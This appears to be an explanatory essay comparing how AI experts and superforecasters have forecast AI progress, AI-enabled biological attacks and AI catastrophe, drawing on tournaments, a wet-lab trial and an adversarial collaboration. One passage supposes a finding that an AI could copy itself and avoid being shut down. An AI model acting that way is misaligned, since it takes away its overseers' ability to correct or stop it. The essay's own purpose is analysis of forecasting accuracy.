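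The biological study most clearly separates human attackers' motive from the feasibility of an attack. Experts were told to assume that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus, yet the median expert put the yearly chance of a large epidemic at only 1.25%. They must have thought that very few people would try, that the remaining steps would still be hard, or that others would intervene. A critic who agreed with them about the biology but expected many people to attempt such an attack could give a much higher figure.

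### Disagreement about what people would do

In 2026, forecasters disagreed about whether AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity, partly because some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into imposing protections. On that view, a high probability of the 50-death event is a reason to assign a lower probability to the larger one. This argument depends on governments having time to act between the two events, and the forecasters agreed that rapid progress would shorten that time.

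The tournament teams disagreed about whether regulation would work and whether people would hand over control of critical systems to AI. Some thought handing over control would look too risky, and others thought it would be too efficient to resist. One Delphi expert was fairly hopeful about rivalry between companies, because developers have an interest in avoiding an accident that turns the public against them and could police each other through a jointly owned insurer. Another expected firms to release models they knew to be dangerous, as car and chemical companies had done with their products.

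Experts' confidence in precautions seems to depend on how specific the precautions are. The biologists thought two named measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. The Delphi panel thought unspecified "pragmatic" efforts would cut the risk from dangerous capabilities by a little under half. The two groups judged different risks, so the comparison proves little by itself, but Saeri and colleagues admit that their experts may each have imagined a different set of policies. One expert could have arrived at 12% by picturing strict laws that mostly fail, and another by picturing mild laws that mostly work.

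## How accurate have experts been, and whose judgement should count for more?

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters'. Neither group has a track record on AI catastrophes, because none has happened, but researchers have checked other predictions about AI from both groups.

### Predicting what novices would do

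Active Site's laboratory trial also tested experts' judgement about feasibility. Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians:

| | Internet only | AI and internet |
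|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do, with or without AI. The virologists, who know this work best, were the least accurate, and the biosecurity experts came between them and the generalists. None of the 15 most accurate forecasters was a virologist. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is only modest evidence that generalists predict such trials better. One possible explanation is that people who do a job every day forget how hard it is for a beginner.

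The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate the novices, not the effect of AI. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The trial was too small to rule out either effect, but its results contradict the predicted success rates with AI. If the true rate had been the superforecasters' 16%, the chance of four or fewer of the 77 novices with AI succeeding would have been about 0.4%.

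The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

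A small change is reasonable, because the trial covered only beginners using the AI of mid-2025, and the outbreak question also counted laboratory accidents. The forecasters would change their estimate more if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. Their median forecast for the outbreak would then be 0.7%. They don't expect such a result soon, as their median forecast for the AI group's success rate is 7% if the trial is repeated in 2026 and 11% if it is repeated in 2030.

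The forecasts of the outbreak also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues suggest that this happened because the forecasters saw the results and each other's predictions. But because they saw both, nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from the evidence and how much from conformity.

### Thirty-eight questions from the 2022 tournament

The broadest check of experts' accuracy covers the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, answers were known for 38 of its 172 questions, on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Educated members of the public did much worse, and their typical score would have put them near the bottom 3% of participants.

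Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
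| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better in every row, giving each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent. All four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the real weight of the evidence is probably much closer to the three to one that a single question would give.

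On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and this time the experts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In these examples the experts expected more change than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts better on AI but worse on climate. Their better record on AI may therefore reflect optimism about technology as much as knowledge of it.

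Combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing the right group of forecasters. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, while the best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

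### Do experts misjudge AI in a consistent direction?

Experts have underestimated AI's test results in several other checks. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched the best team of virologists on a written test at least five years earlier than most participants in the 2025 study of biological risk had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI probably also performs strongly on long-form biological questions, another ability included in that study.

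Mathematics was a bigger surprise. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). AI solved one of the seven in September 2026 by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). That summer, top human and AI forecasters had given this a 5% chance of happening in 2026 (Alexander, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026).

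Together with the Active Site result, this suggests that experts underestimate what AI can do on a test and overestimate how much difference it makes in practice. One explanation comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, in which the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly. Driverless taxis, for example, have to expand one city at a time and satisfy one regulator after another.

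The evidence on practical effects is much more mixed than that on tests. Todd finds that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic growth or employment so far. But they underestimated AI's use at work, expecting it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the true figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters also underestimated AI companies' sales, predicting that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

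Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people who follow AI closely were accurate on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, respondents expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. But they expected $16 billion in annualised revenue for three leading AI companies, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, more than three times the actual share.

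These forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "High" in 2025, which it did. Epoch AI concludes that they underestimated how much AI could help people with biology. Active Site's trial, which used AI from the same year, suggests that forecasters overestimated this help. The trial is better evidence of how much AI helps novices than a company's precautionary rating is.

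Some forecasters have also expected AI to improve faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, described AI progress accelerating to superintelligence during 2027. Two of the people behind it, Lifland and Kokotajlo, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimate that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, or about 75% on data available by July 2026. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at earlier forecasts, from a 2016 survey of 352 AI scientists, and judged their predictions for 32 milestones "just right" overall.

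The evidence that most forecasters have recently underestimated AI's test results is fairly strong, even though many of the cases share one cause. The claim that they overestimate its practical effects is much weaker, because it relies heavily on a single trial in which nine people succeeded, and the figures for revenue and use at work contradict it.

Forecasters can also correct a known bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which experts and superforecasters both underestimated benchmark results. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers had improved but the superforecasters had not. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, however, superforecasters on the standing panel raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did, the Forecasting Research Institute reports.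 They now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. Adjusting superforecasters' new estimates upwards because of their old mistakes may therefore correct for a bias they have already corrected themselves.

### Eight weeks of argument

If experts and superforecasters disagreed only because they knew different things, discussion should bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, and published the results in 2024. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating, online and in video calls.

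The worried participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely to arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the worried group gave 88%. The superforecasters' past underestimates of AI's test results therefore don't directly undermine a low estimate of risk made on the assumption that AI will be very capable.

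The groups differed in what they expected to happen after such AI arrived. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group began with the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans. They expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

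The participants looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning whether this had happened would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap by only about 1.2 points. A person's forecast already reflects what they expect to see by 2030, so only a surprise can move it far. The two sides would also probably disagree less to begin with if one event could settle the argument.

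The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. The forecasts were closer partly because the question covered a wider range of harms. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times the 0.12% chance they gave to an existential catastrophe by then. They must therefore have expected either most of these harms to fall short of an existential catastrophe or most of the danger to come after 2100.

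The project shows that two well-informed groups can understand each other and still give estimates that differ more than a hundredfold. It included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how experts in general respond to argument.

### A forecast that was not a probability

Readers also have to know what question the experts answered. The first report from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, misstated it. The report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world of 2030 would most closely match a scenario of rapid AI progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030.

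The difference can be large. Suppose a panellist thinks that 85% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and that 20% would choose it even if it weren't. If that panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, they should expect 35% of the panel to choose it. An answer of 23% would instead imply that they give rapid progress only about a 5% chance.

The post suggests that many panellists misread the question, which was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster has admitted doing so. Nobody can tell which question each person answered. The institute corrected the wording of its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It explained that it asked about the panel's vote in 2030 because researchers can score that prediction, whereas people might still disagree then about how fast progress had been. The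 post accepts this reason but recommends also asking how likely the scenario is. It adds that the error affects one of the 18 questions and doesn't invalidate the rest.

A commenter also objected that even the slow scenario describes a lot of progress. In it, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Respondents may have treated this as a baseline and predicted faster progress than they would have unprompted. The panel's later catastrophe forecasts assume a similar slow scenario, so someone who expects less progress could reasonably give a lower risk than the panel's "slow" figure.

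### What each kind of expert knows

AI researchers' judgement should count for most on what AI will soon be able to do. They see the systems up close, and in the tournament the domain experts gave more accurate probabilities on AI than the superforecasters did. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) acknowledges that political experts have predicted worse than simple statistical trends, but argues that progress in many technologies is fairly regular over long periods, even when single breakthroughs are not. That is a reason to trust AI researchers about trends in capability, but it doesn't apply to how many people would attempt an attack or how governments would respond.

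Virologists and engineers know the obstacles. An outsider could easily leave out a step that takes a specialist years to master, so a risk model built without specialists is likely to be wrong. But the virologists' forecasts of the Active Site trial showed that knowing the steps is different from predicting how often other people will complete them. It makes sense to have specialists list the obstacles and explain how each one could fail, then to check their estimates against trials where possible.

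Generalists are useful for questions about human behaviour, where past frequencies help and no single profession has the answer. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, cite growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait, so people who have predicted well tend to keep doing so. However, this evidence comes largely from geopolitics. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own fields, but also that superforecasters' skill does not necessarily transfer between fields. It seems to have transferred badly to forecasting AI progress.

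The natural solution is to divide the question so that each group answers the part that best suits its record or training. AI researchers could estimate when a capability will arrive, specialists could judge what else an attacker would need, and generalists could estimate how many people would try and how often others would stop them. But how many people would try depends partly on how easy the AI makes it, so the generalists need the specialists' answers first, and an early mistake would affect every later estimate.

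For someone who only wants a single figure, the exact weights matter less than one might expect from the debate over them. In the tournament, the median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. Weighting the two groups equally gives 7.1%. Giving the AI experts four-fifths of the weight raises this to 10%, and giving the superforecasters four-fifths lowers it to 4.1%. The highest figure is about two and a half times the lowest, and many precautions worthwhile at 10% would still be worthwhile at 4%. The weights matter much more when combining the estimates of the two sides of the adversarial collaboration, which differ by a factor of more than 150.

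In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but not by a statistically significant margin. AI systems may still not offer a neutral check on human forecasts about AI. Alexander reports that they have underestimated AI progress just as people have. About a year ago, they were also significantly worse at conditional questions, the kind that AI risk researchers most need answered.

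### Who has a stake in the answer?

Leaders of AI companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their products will do, but Todd finds that they were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months. Someone who expected anything they promised in six months to take between six and 18 months would have predicted fairly well. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their forecasts, but it doesn't prove them wrong. They also see systems that nobody else can use yet. However, their record on capabilities is little evidence of how accurate their estimates of risk are, and on risk they may have reasons to sound either reassuring or alarming.

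One commenter on the adversarial collaboration suggested that the worried group relied on long arguments because they were predicting a break with the past and so had more to explain. Another agreed that this was probably the reason, but added that the worried participants also had more to lose by changing their minds. This second commenter argued that their work is among the most important in history if they are right about AI, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

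Superforecasters have professional interests too, particularly in whether AI will replace them. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the panel's views on when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment, whose business is superforecasting, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report gave a very different picture from the summary. The objection may be correct, but the company benefits if readers believe it.

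Social ties may influence experts' judgement more than money does. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative signs for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Relying on peers is sensible if they have good evidence, but it also means that 20 people who agree may provide little more information than one.

Self-selection affects opinions about risk more clearly than it affects accuracy. The worried participants in the adversarial collaboration came recommended by staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in the effective altruism movement, so the group's 20% is not evidence of how common that view is. Most of the 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed came through an AI newsletter and social media posts, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. The respondents still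 predicted most benchmarks well, and those who expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

### Does a good record say anything about rare disasters?

In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so the record so far gives no reason to prefer the optimists or the pessimists.

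Such a link would be hard to find even if it existed. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, 2022) consider forecasting tournaments badly suited to the subject, because feedback comes slowly and nobody has found good short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes. Short-term scores can also mislead, because a forecaster who always ruled out disaster would score well every year until one occurred. In the tournament, the simple rule that nothing will change did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

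Years without a disaster also do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another at 1%. After ten years without one, the evidence favours the first person by only about 1.09 to 1. A reader who trusted them equally at first should now give the first a 52% chance of being right.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 1%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he says so, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't. The answer will be evidence about how quickly AI develops, and disagreement over that explained little of the gap between the sceptics and the worried group.
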